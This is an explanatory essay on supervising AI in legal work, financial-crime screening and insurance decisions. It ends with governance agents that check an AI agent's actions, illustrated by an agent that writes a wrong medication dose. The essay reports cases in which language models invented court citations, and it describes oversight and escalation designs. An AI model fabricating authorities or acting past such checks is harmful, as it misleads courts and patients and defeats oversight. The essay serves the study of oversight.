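California's guidance is stricter. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI agents at the request of the state's Supreme Court, makes lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". Read literally, this would require a lawyer to approve every question an agent asks a prospective client. The State Bar probably did not mean that, because it also wants oversight to increase with the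 system's autonomy, which would be pointless if a lawyer had to approve everything. It more clearly bans agents from filing documents or communicating with a court by themselves, and from sending client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review.

During client intake, a firm collects information from people who want a lawyer. The Oregon State Bar considered whether AI agents may talk to these people autonomously and answered "Yes, qualified", according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). The qualifications include understanding how the tool works and protecting confidential information. An agent can do little harm by collecting names and dates, but it can do a great deal by telling an injured worker there is no case, because the worker may give up and miss the deadline for suing. A firm could sensibly let the agent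 gather facts but have a lawyer decide every refusal.

The Alabama State Bar also issued an opinion in 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Use*, which applies lawyers' existing duties to AI and creates no new ones.

English law offers the most direct support for sampling, although the leading case concerns human staff rather than AI. In *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), the Court of Appeal held that unauthorised staff may conduct litigation if an authorised lawyer supervises them properly and stays responsible. Some tasks will need approval "before things are done", but for routine work, regular meetings and checking a sample of the work may be enough.

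The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, decides what proper supervision involves. Under its *Effective supervision guidance*, a supervisor should know something about each matter, monitor "a meaningful sample", or do both, depending on the risk. The guidance's example of failure, reported in Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*, is a solicitor with their own caseload who supervised ten paralegals and reviewed the paralegals' work only every few months.

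A solicitor is responsible for routine letters whether a paralegal or an AI agent writes them, which lends some support to checking both by sampling. But a language model may invent a supporting case when it can't find one, whereas a paralegal will normally say so. An agent can also write more letters in an afternoon than a paralegal writes in months, so its supervisor has to review samples much more often.

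These rules mostly require a reasonable system of checks. Only California's wording suggests that everything needs approval, and all of the rules are strictest about court work.

### Supervision by sampling in document review

Parties to a lawsuit often have to give each other the relevant documents they hold, a process called discovery in the United States and disclosure in England. A large company may have to search millions of e-mails, far more than its lawyers can read.

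In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from their decisions and scores the rest. In a common version, lawyers read the highest-scoring documents, the software learns from those decisions too, and the cycle repeats until new batches contain very few relevant documents. The lawyers then discard the documents they haven't read. Language models can now sort documents by following written instructions instead.

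Lawyers usually read the documents that the software keeps before handing them over, so they are in the loop for those. They supervise the software's decisions to discard documents by checking a sample, and nobody reads most of the discarded documents.

The check on the discarded pile is called an elusion test because it looks for relevant documents that eluded the search. Suppose the review found 9,000 relevant documents and discarded 100,000. Lawyers read a random 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 15 relevant ones.

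- Elusion rate: 15 / 1,500 = 1%
- Relevant documents missed: 1% of 100,000 = about 1,000
- Recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found: 9,000 / (9,000 + 1,000) = about 90%

The elusion rate in the sample may differ by chance from the rate in the whole pile. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56% to 1.64%, so the review missed between 560 and 1,640 relevant documents and its recall was between 85% and 94%. If the sample were four times as large and had the same elusion rate, the range for recall would narrow to between 87% and 92%. At 50 documents an hour, reading 1,500 documents takes 30 hours, reading 6,000 takes 120 hours, and reading the whole pile would take 2,000 hours.

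A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the relevant documents. If the review had found only 500 relevant documents and missed the same 1,000, the elusion rate would still be 1%, but recall would be 33%. An opponent who hears that "99% of the discarded documents were irrelevant" should ask how many relevant ones the review found.

The lawyers who read the sample also make mistakes. If they overlooked five relevant documents among the 1,500, the sample actually contained 20, so the review missed about 1,330 relevant documents and its recall was 87%. One remedy is to have a second lawyer read the sample without knowing that the documents came from the discarded pile.

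Recall also gives every document the same weight. Suppose one of the 15 missed documents is an e-mail in which a manager admits to hiding a defect. Finding one such e-mail in a sample of 1,500 suggests there are about 67 in the pile, with a 95% interval from two to about 370. A lawyer who finds one should resume the search, even if recall is high.

Courts have accepted computer-assisted document review for more than a decade. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex discrimination case with about three million e-mails, federal magistrate judge Andrew Peck approved its use over the plaintiffs' objections. The defendant's plan included reading 2,399 of the discarded documents to check that they were irrelevant. Peck noted that the rules of civil procedure do not require perfection. He approved the method before anyone had results, so the decision doesn't establish what level of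 recall is good enough. The English High Court approved similar software in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016).

Poor results from older methods strengthened the case for technology-assisted review. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron studied a keyword search of about 40,000 documents in a lawsuit over a train accident. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack (2011) later compared technology-assisted review with people reading every document. On average, technology-assisted review found 77% of the relevant documents and the human readers found 59%. The comparison covered only five search topics and two technology-assisted teams, but it is good evidence against treating human reading as the gold standard.

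Mistakes in document review are also fairly easy to correct. A party that finds more relevant documents before trial can hand them over late, though it may have to pay for the delay. Giving the other side a confidential letter between client and lawyer is harder to repair. American federal courts can order that such a slip does not waive the client's right to confidentiality, so the client gets the letter back, but the other side's lawyers may already have read it. Many firms therefore have a person check documents that might be confidential before sending them, even when software has done the rest of the review.

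### Why one invented citation is different

A recall of 90% is respectable in document review. A brief in which 90% of the cited cases exist could end a lawyer's career.

Suppose a brief cites 30 cases and the software invents 1% of its citations. The brief has about a 26% chance of containing at least one fake. If it contains exactly one, a lawyer who checks three of the 30 citations at random will miss it nine times in ten. Checking all 30 at five minutes each takes two and a half hours, so checking only a sample saves too little time to justify the risk.

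Software can do part of the citation checking by looking up each case in a database of real cases and blocking the brief if one is missing. This would catch invented cases, the crudest errors, but a lawyer would still have to read the cited passage to catch a real case cited for something its judge never decided.

An error can harm the other party before anyone notices it. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two cases that do not exist. The wife had to appeal, and in June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside in *Shahid v. Esaam* and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected that AI had made up the cases but could not be sure.

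No official body keeps a worldwide count of such cases. The best-known database, maintained by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, passed 500 decisions in November 2025 and has certainly grown since. It includes many decisions involving people who represented themselves, and it omits undetected fakes. In England and Wales, the SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette, but these also cover poor supervision and breaches of confidentiality.

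Courts usually punish lawyers for failing to check AI output. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a lawyer defending Alabama's former prisons commissioner added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without verifying them. Two colleagues whose names were on the motions had not used ChatGPT, but they had not checked the citations either. Federal judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

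English courts take the same view. The SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI* (August 2026) discusses *Ayinde v Haringey*, a 2025 judgment covering two cases. In one, a solicitor had relied on the client's own AI research. The filing cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist, and the court referred the solicitor to the SRA. The SRA warns that supervisors may also be in breach if false citations reach a court "without adequate review and/or supervision".

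Large firms can also make mistakes with AI. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* describes how Pinsent Masons, an international firm, misled the High Court in *Cork v Smith* (2026) by relying on AI search results, then reported itself to the SRA. A registered foreign lawyer faced a harsher outcome in September 2026, when he or she was struck off after using misleading AI-generated quotes and citations before the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (Rose, 2026, *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*). The lawyer was already defending a disciplinary case, so the citations may not have been the only reason.

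### Garfield.Law, a firm built on AI

At Garfield.Law, a firm the SRA authorised in May 2025, software does most of the drafting under supervision. The firm helps people and small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court in England and Wales.

Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes software that pursues unpaid invoices. A user uploads the invoice and any contract, and the software checks whether the claim is too old and whether the debtor is solvent. It then drafts a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the debtor replies, the software drafts a response. It can go on to issue a claim, apply for judgment if the debtor ignores the claim, and prepare the papers for trial.

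The SRA requires the software to get the client's approval before each step and bars it from proposing case law. The ban on case law removes almost all the risk of invented precedents, and a small debt claim usually doesn't need case law. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces.

The client is therefore in the loop, but mainly as a check on the facts. A plumber can see that the letter has the wrong amount but probably not that it has the wrong legal basis, which is the solicitor's job to catch. At launch the founder, Philip Young, checked every output himself. The Law Gazette noted that this would not be viable if the service took off, and Young planned to move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the results. It isn't clear whether he checked documents before or after they went out, so the solicitor may have been on the loop from the start.

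By June 2026, clients had started more than 600 claims and the firm had recovered or resolved more than £500,000, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. The firm had also won its first trial, in which Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees and defeated a counterclaim. The software prepared the claim, the response to the counterclaim, four witness statements and the trial bundle, and a human barrister argued the case.

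Accounts of the supervision in that case conflict. *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026) reported that no lawyer oversaw the work before trial. The UK government's *Illustrative use cases for the Legal Services AI Growth Lab* describes a service supervised by a regulated solicitor, with monitoring that the SRA agreed to. The government's account is more credible as a description of the firm, since the firm's authorisation depends on supervision and the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists Young as head of legal practice. Both accounts could be true if the firm already checks only a sample of cases and nobody checked this one, but there is no public evidence that it has started sampling.

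One solicitor may still be able to check every document. If 600 claims in just over a year each produced five documents, and each document took ten minutes to check, the work would take 500 hours, or less than ten hours a week. At 6,000 claims over the same period, checking would take more than two full-time solicitors, and checking only a sample would become tempting.

One win is weak evidence of accuracy, because a good claim can succeed despite mediocre paperwork. Sampled error rates for each type of document would be much more useful. Young has said the firm tracks quality mathematically, but it has not published such error rates.

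If Garfield does start sampling, it should check some types of document more closely than others. A clumsy reminder does little harm, because the firm can send another. Missing the deadline for answering a counterclaim could lose the client the case. An application for default judgment needs the most care, because it affects someone who never chose to use Garfield. If the debtor has moved house and the claim goes to the old address, the court may enter judgment without hearing from them. That judgment can stay on a public register for six years unless they pay within a month or get it set aside. A solicitor should approve every application for default judgment and can reasonably sample the reminders.

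### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it instead of a court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely on documents, if both sides agree to use it. The software analyses their submissions, summarises the claims and drafts a reasoned award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the award. The draft has no effect until the arbitrator issues it.

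Prior approval makes sense here because an award is very hard to undo. An American court can set one aside for reasons such as fraud, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but ordinarily not because the arbitrator misread the contract. A sampling audit that found a mistake a month later would help future parties but not the contractor who had already lost.

Approval could still be weak protection, because the arbitrator reads a fluent draft that already contains a conclusion. Doctors in the automation bias experiments did badly in that situation. The Association could test this by giving some case files to a second arbitrator who has not seen the draft. If the second arbitrators disagreed with the first much more often than two arbitrators working without AI disagree with each other, the first ones would probably be deferring to the software.

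A different design would allow supervision. The AI's award could take effect after 30 days unless the losing side asked for a human to decide the case afresh. That would create a long intervention window and might suit a dispute over a few hundred dollars. But people who lack money, time or confidence are the least likely to ask, so they would suffer most of the uncorrected errors.

### What separates these tasks

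Whether AI can do a legal task under supervision depends mostly on whether the lawyer can measure its errors, how long there is to correct them, and how they affect a person's rights.

| Task | Can anyone measure the errors? | Time to correct | Effect on rights | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting documents for disclosure | Yes, with an elusion test | Often weeks or months before trial | Usually indirect | Sample the discarded pile |
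| Client intake | Partly, since people who are turned away rarely complain | Until the deadline for suing | A wrong refusal can end a claim | Supervise, but a lawyer decides refusals |
| Debt reminders | Yes, by sampling letters | Days or weeks | Small | Sample |
| Default judgment | Partly, since some debtors never learn of the claim | Short | A court judgment against the debtor | A solicitor approves |
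| Court submissions | Yes, one citation at a time | Until the judge relies on them | Can decide the case | A lawyer approves |
| Arbitration awards | Poorly, since arbitrators disagree | Almost none | Binding on both sides | An arbitrator approves |

Sampling is the wrong way to supervise court submissions, even though invented citations are the easiest errors in the table to detect. Sampling gives an error rate, which is useful when the lawyer can tolerate some errors and needs to know how many there are. A court tolerates a search that misses a tenth of the relevant e-mails, because finding the rest would cost more than they are worth to the case. Even one invented precedent is unacceptable to the court, however, because the lawyer could have caught the error in five minutes.

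## Can compliance checks and decisions on claims be reviewed afterwards?

A bank that screens payments and an insurer that decides claims can both review a sample of their software's decisions afterwards, but the review does far more good at the bank. If the bank's reviewers find a suspicious payment that the software dismissed, the bank can reopen the case, report it and fix the rule without waiting for an outsider to complain. A patient whose insurer's software wrongly refuses to cover three weeks in a nursing home usually has to notice the mistake, collect records and appeal while still ill, and even a successful appeal may come after the patient has gone home.

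It matters whether an organisation uses software to monitor its own conduct or to decide what a person receives. Some software is used for both. When a bank uses a program to flag a customer's payments for investigation, it is monitoring its own business. If it then closes the account because of the program's score, the program has also helped determine whether that person can have a bank account.

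### Screening for financial crime

Banks must look for signs of money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime. Software raises an alert when transactions match a rule or a statistical model flags them as unusual, such as when a customer deposits slightly under $10,000 in cash three days running. Other software, or an analyst, then closes the alert or escalates it to an investigator. If the investigator finds grounds for suspicion, the bank files a report with the authorities. In the United States, the report goes to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), generally within 30 days of detection. Later, the bank samples the closed alerts to check whether any should have been reported.

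Most alerts are false alarms. Banks surveyed in 2018 by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. The ratio is crude because one report can cover several alerts, but with so many false alarms, banks want software to close the obvious ones.

Suppose software closes 6,000 of a bank's 10,000 alerts, and reviewers check a random sample of 300 closed alerts and find three that the bank should have reported. That suggests the software wrongly closed about 60, with a 95% interval from 12 to 174. The bank can look for what the three cases have in common, search the other 5,700 closed alerts for the same pattern and file late reports. The money may have been moved by then, but a late report can still help investigators.

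Sanctions screening leaves much less time for review. The software compares the names on a payment with government lists before the bank releases the money. Closing an alert may therefore send funds to someone on a list, and the bank probably can't get them back. American authorities can also penalise a company that didn't know it was dealing with a listed party. The software can reasonably close alerts on clear mismatches, such as a different birth date and nationality, but an analyst should decide on any closer match before the payment leaves.

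A small fault in name matching can last for years. In 2019 Apple paid about $467,000 to settle allegations that it had dealt with a sanctioned Slovenian software company. Apple's screening tool had failed to match "SIS DOO" in its records with "SIS d.o.o." on the official list.

Sampling closed alerts would not have exposed that fault, because the software never raised an alert. TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in 2024 to American money-laundering charges, had left 92% of its transaction volume outside automated monitoring for about six years. Banks can look for such gaps by testing transactions just below the alert threshold. U.S. Bank, which had capped its alerts according to how many staff it had, ran such tests, and its staff found that 30% to 80% of the transactions they reviewed led to a suspicious activity report. The bank then stopped the testing, and in 2018 it agreed to pay $613 million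 in penalties.

Those figures are unusually bad, come from one bank with an old system, and measure missing alerts rather than wrongly closed ones. Published error rates for automated closure are scarce. American regulators allow automation but have not set a maximum error rate. In a 2018 joint statement, FinCEN and the federal banking agencies encouraged banks to experiment with AI for this work. Their October 2025 guidance says that a bank does not have to document a decision not to file a report. A bank that lets software close alerts should document these decisions anyway, for the people who review the sample.

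From July 2027, the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will let banks use automated decisions, including for monitoring, but will require meaningful human intervention in decisions to accept, refuse or drop a customer. Customers will be able to ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, though not the bank's report to the authorities.

### Continuous compliance in health care

Foley & Lardner's *From Static Compliance to Living Compliance* argues for monitoring a hospital's paperwork in a similar way. Two of the law firm's partners wrote it with both co-founders of XY.AI, which builds software for such monitoring. It offers no data on errors or savings.

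Foley and XY.AI argue that hospitals rely on employees to remember which forms need a signature, which authorisations are about to expire and what each insurer requires. The hospital discovers their mistakes when an insurer refuses a claim or an auditor arrives, perhaps years later, when the employee may have left. Foley and XY.AI would turn the policies into rules that an AI agent applies before each claim goes out. A language model would interpret the request, and separate software would carry it out under fixed rules, so that the same inputs always gave the same result. The agent could check by itself that a form is signed, but a person would approve a complex claim. A log would let an auditor replay each decision.

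It is much easier to add a missing signature before a claim goes out than to explain its absence to an auditor two years later. If the hospital sends a wrong claim, it can usually correct it without the patient having to do anything. US law generally gives a provider 60 days after identifying a Medicare overpayment to report it and return the money.

However, Foley & Lardner are too confident that an organisation can answer "definitively" whether its system is configured correctly. Fixed rules make software consistent, but if a rule misstates an insurer's contract, the software will repeat the error every time it applies that rule. The language model could also misinterpret the request before the software applies the rules.

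They also recommend starting with work where errors are "financial rather than clinical", and they include requests for prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. But errors in these requests can also be clinical, since a patient may wait weeks for an operation if an agent leaves out a scan. A hospital could let the agent assemble and send the requests, but a person should see every refusal and overdue answer the same day.

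### Two insurers in court

The best-known lawsuits concern the insurer's side of the process. UnitedHealth's nH Predict compares a patient with about six million earlier patients and estimates how many days of care they will need after leaving hospital. Wendell Potter, a critic of health insurers, recounts the lead plaintiff's case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

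UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, but some evidence suggests that it at least influenced them. According to Potter, internal documents from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. A clinician working to such a target has little freedom to disagree with the software, even if the clinician signs the decision.

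A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The extra denials weren't necessarily wrong, since the insurer might previously have paid for care that patients didn't need, but the increase was a good reason to have independent doctors check a sample of them.

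The court has allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth stated in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the case depends partly on whether they did. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's internal AI board reviewed it. The company did not have to disclose the source code. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

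Cigna's system, PxDx, checks whether a treatment's billing code matches one of the diagnoses for which Cigna pays, and a doctor signs the refusals. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) repeats ProPublica's finding that Cigna refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, with doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna has said that PxDx doesn't deny anyone care because it reviews claims only after treatment. That timing matters medically, but the patient may still have to pay for the treatment.

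In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs describe this as denying claims en masse "without meaningful medical review". In March 2025, a federal judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, some claims were filed too late, and three plaintiffs could not show that PxDx was used to refuse their treatment. Patients often can't tell whether software was used in a refusal, which makes its use harder to challenge.

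Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, when the parties proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) to finish arguing over class-action status in March 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. Neither the Minnesota court nor the California court has decided whether the insurers did what the patients allege.

### Software may approve, but only a person may refuse

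Lawmakers have responded with a rule that lets software approve a request by itself but requires a clinician to make any refusal. The law firm Mintz (2026) observes that states have passed laws on AI in health care, some of which cover claims decisions, to ensure that people are appropriately involved. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR can also restrict refusals that are solely automated.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the patient's history and circumstances. State law generally doesn't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves or to Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance for older Americans.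 However, federal rules for Medicare Advantage also require a suitable professional to review a medical-necessity denial before the plan issues it.

The clinician is on the loop for approvals and in the loop for refusals because the two kinds of mistake are likely to cause different harm. An insurer that wrongly approves a treatment loses money, but it can spread the loss over many customers and use a later audit to avoid repeating the mistake. A patient who is wrongly refused treatment bears the harm alone and may not be able to wait for the audit.

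The rule also saves work. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, and software approves 800 and passes 200 to clinicians. At ten minutes per request, the clinicians need about 33 hours, instead of 167 to review them all. But if 60 of the 200 requests should be approved, clinicians who recognise 70% of these will wrongly refuse 18 patients. If they recognise only 20%, which is about how often the inexperienced radiologists resisted wrong advice, they will wrongly refuse 48.

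A required signature therefore protects patients only if the clinician has time to read the case and nothing to lose by disagreeing. Cigna's doctors signed every refusal, but at 1.2 seconds each they can't have considered the cases carefully. An insurer could test its reviewers by planting requests that clearly qualify for approval, much as a clinic can plant errors.

Approvals also need some checking, because unnecessary treatment can hurt patients. Reviewing a sample afterwards is usually enough, but the procedures most likely to do harm need review beforehand.

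### WISeR, Medicare's test of the rule

Since January 2026, the asymmetric rule has had a large test in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorisation. In six states, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. If a doctor doesn't ask for approval first, the claim is reviewed before payment.

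Private companies handle the requests with AI and other tools. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) wants to "drive towards 'auto-approvals'", according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, but a human clinician must review every refusal. One company, Innovaccer, whose software wasn't ready, told CMS about a month before launch that it would automatically approve every request until it could finish the work, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group and critic of WISeR, obtained by suing CMS.

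The payment system gives companies a financial incentive to refuse requests. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company earns a share of what Medicare saves when it refuses a request that doesn't meet the coverage rules. It can earn this only once per patient and service, and loses it if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, at the company's expense. CMS also audits decisions and cuts payments for inaccuracy or slowness, but EFF reports that a low quality score reduces them by only 5–10%. A company that earned $100 for a refusal would therefore still get at least $90 with a poor score, unless someone overturned the refusal or CMS withheld payment altogether.

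The early results are troubling but hard to interpret. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, so a high refusal rate could be correct. In Texas, the companies initially approved 62% of requests, and the rate rose to 84% after human review, according to a *Washington Post* analysis cited in EFF's complaint and reported by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). If those figures are right, people approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not been approved at first. That suggests the reviewers were not simply confirming the initial decisions, and that refusals by software alone would have hurt many patients. The figures don't show whether the remaining 16 refusals were right.

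Delay is a bigger gap in the rule. CMS expects an answer within three days, but Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* reports that in February the agency told the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. These patients have not been refused anything, so no clinician has to look at their cases. California's ban on delays by software addresses this, but it would not prevent a backlog caused by too few staff.

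The rule also can't protect patients whose doctors never make a request. University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* describes a study in *JAMA* that compared the six states with the rest of the country. Back injections fell by 15% over the first six months and the other targeted services by about 20%. Services that CMS had dropped from its plans for the programme showed no significant change, which is good evidence that the programme caused the fall. The effect on injections shrank from 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, perhaps because doctors had learned the process. The researchers could not tell whether the treatment patients missed would have helped them.

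WISeR was still running in early December 2026. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress first, because it substantially affects the rights of patients and providers. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering the programme's repeal. Federal funding expires on 11 December, and opponents may use the next spending bill to try again to repeal it.

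### Why appeals are a poor measure of errors

Appeals are weak evidence about denials that nobody challenged, though insurers and their critics both cite them. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals against nH Predict denials, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, so the widely repeated "90% error rate" covers only the 20 denials that were appealed.

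The table shows the range of error rates consistent with the appeal results if every appeal is decided correctly. The lowest rate assumes that all the unchallenged denials were right, and the highest assumes that they were all wrong.

| | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
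| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |

The Medicare Advantage figures are approximate and come from Potter. Insurers refused 3.2 million requests that year, so even the lowest rate would mean about 300,000 wrong refusals. Some of these may have been justified by the information available at the time, because a doctor can win an appeal by sending a document that was missing from the original request.

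The true rate of wrongful denials is probably between the extremes, but appeals alone can't establish it. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so appeal results may overstate the error rate among the other denials. But people who are very ill, live alone or can't wait for a decision are less likely to appeal, and their denials may be just as wrong. An insurer that waits for appeals will therefore learn least about the patients in greatest need of protection.

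Reviewing a random sample of denials would give a far better estimate of how many are wrong. If independent clinicians reviewed 400 denials and judged 30% of them wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 25% to 35%. At 20 minutes per denial, the review would take about 133 hours. The clinicians would need each patient's full medical record, which the doctors in Utah's pilot lacked.

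Routine monitoring can also help an insurer decide what to investigate. A sudden rise in denials, stays that nearly always end on the predicted day, and reviews that take a second each are warning signs, even if no patient complains. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), members of Congress asked CMS for some such figures, including how often WISeR refusals lead to appeals, how often the appeals succeed, and what share of refused requests Medicare eventually pays for. Those figures would help outsiders compare the contractors, but if CMS published its own audits of randomly selected decisions, they would be better evidence of accuracy.

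### One faulty rule, 433,000 people

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much damage a simple rule can do even when people can appeal. The government used it from 2015 to 2019 to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. The rule, which involved no machine learning, spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

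If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half, the software averaged their A$26,000 annual income over all 26 fortnights. It then counted the resulting A$1,000 a fortnight as income they had hidden while unemployed, although they had earned nothing in those weeks and owed nothing.

Officials had previously checked such discrepancies themselves, often by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Checks rose from roughly 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week at the peak. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

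Some people appealed, and their appeals identified the fault. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare cases, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department didn't challenge the ruling in a higher court, but it kept using the method. It treated the decision as settling only that person's case, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same problem couldn't rely on it. The scheme continued for more than two years after the ruling.

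Aggregate monitoring could have exposed the problem much sooner. Before launch, the department could have compared averaged incomes with real payslips in a few hundred old cases. After launch, it could have counted how many debts shrank or disappeared when people sent in payslips, and grouped its tribunal defeats by reason. It could also have collected pay records itself for a random sample of people who hadn't replied. If 30% of the debts had been wrong, a sample of 20 would have had a 99.9% chance of including at least one wrong debt.

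The reviewers would have had to check the debts against payslips and the law, though. A reviewer who checked only whether the software had run as programmed would have found no errors, because the software had correctly divided each income by 26.

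## What do embedded governance agents do?

A governance agent is software that checks an AI agent's proposed actions against rules and can allow, block, record or escalate them. The Robodebt scheme had no check between its averaging rule and its debt letters. A second program could have held every letter that relied on averaged income alone until an official had the person's payslips.

A governance agent is "embedded" if an action can't take effect until the agent has finished checking it. An auditor who reads the log the next morning isn't embedded, because the patient may already have taken a wrong dose by the time the auditor finds it. A monitor that alerts a nurse but doesn't hold the message isn't embedded either, though it may still be useful.

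A person approves only the actions that the software escalates, so patients depend on the quality of the rules for the rest.

The idea is older than today's language models. Kampik and colleagues proposed governing agents through norms, policies and preferences. In their example, a robotic arm at a vaccination centre releases a batch from the cold store only if the request satisfies a policy. *AI Managing Agent-Based Healthcare Processes* (Grange, Ryuawa and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "governance agents" for software that monitors whether a healthcare agent complies with privacy law. Its conceptual proposal also includes oversight for groups of agents and for the whole system. Some governance agents are a few lines of ordinary code, so the word "agent" can be misleading.

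### Three kinds of check

A fixed rule compares a proposed action with a condition written in advance. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) gives examples such as requiring approval for e-mails to people outside a trusted list and escalating payments above a limit. The rule needs the relevant fact in a form it can test. For example, a rule that limits the dose in milligrams can't check "take two tablets each morning" unless it also has the strength of each tablet.

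A language model can judge text that a fixed rule can't interpret. Google's diagnostic system AMIE used a second component of this kind to check each reply for individual medical advice. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a "Critic" that reviews the working agent's plan before the agent acts. The Critic can approve the plan, ask for changes, reject it, question the user or escalate, but it can't use any tools. It runs separately from the working agent and has more conservative instructions, but if both use the same model, they may make the same mistake.

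A coordinator estimates how risky a task is, then decides how thoroughly it should be checked and by whom. In Pan and Hou's system, a simple query goes straight to the fixed checks, while a task that changes data also goes to the Critic. If the change is large or far-reaching, its results are checked as well. A hospital's coordinator might send a change in a patient's heart medication to a cardiologist and an incorrect address to the ward clerk.

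These kinds work together. Cheng and colleagues use a fixed rule to detect a command that would delete files and a language model to assess it. A hospital that combines them should let the model add restrictions but never lift a block, because otherwise one bad judgement by the model could cancel the rule against opioids.

### One action, step by step

Suppose a patient with heart failure is going home. The signed prescription is for 40 mg a day of furosemide, which removes excess fluid, but a ward note mentions a possible increase to 80 mg. The working agent treats the note as a decision, writes 80 mg in the discharge instructions and proposes to send them to the patient's phone.

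The agent has no password for the messaging system, so it must submit a request to the governance layer, the software that runs all the checks. The request contains the message text, the recipient, the drug, the dose and the document the agent took the dose from.

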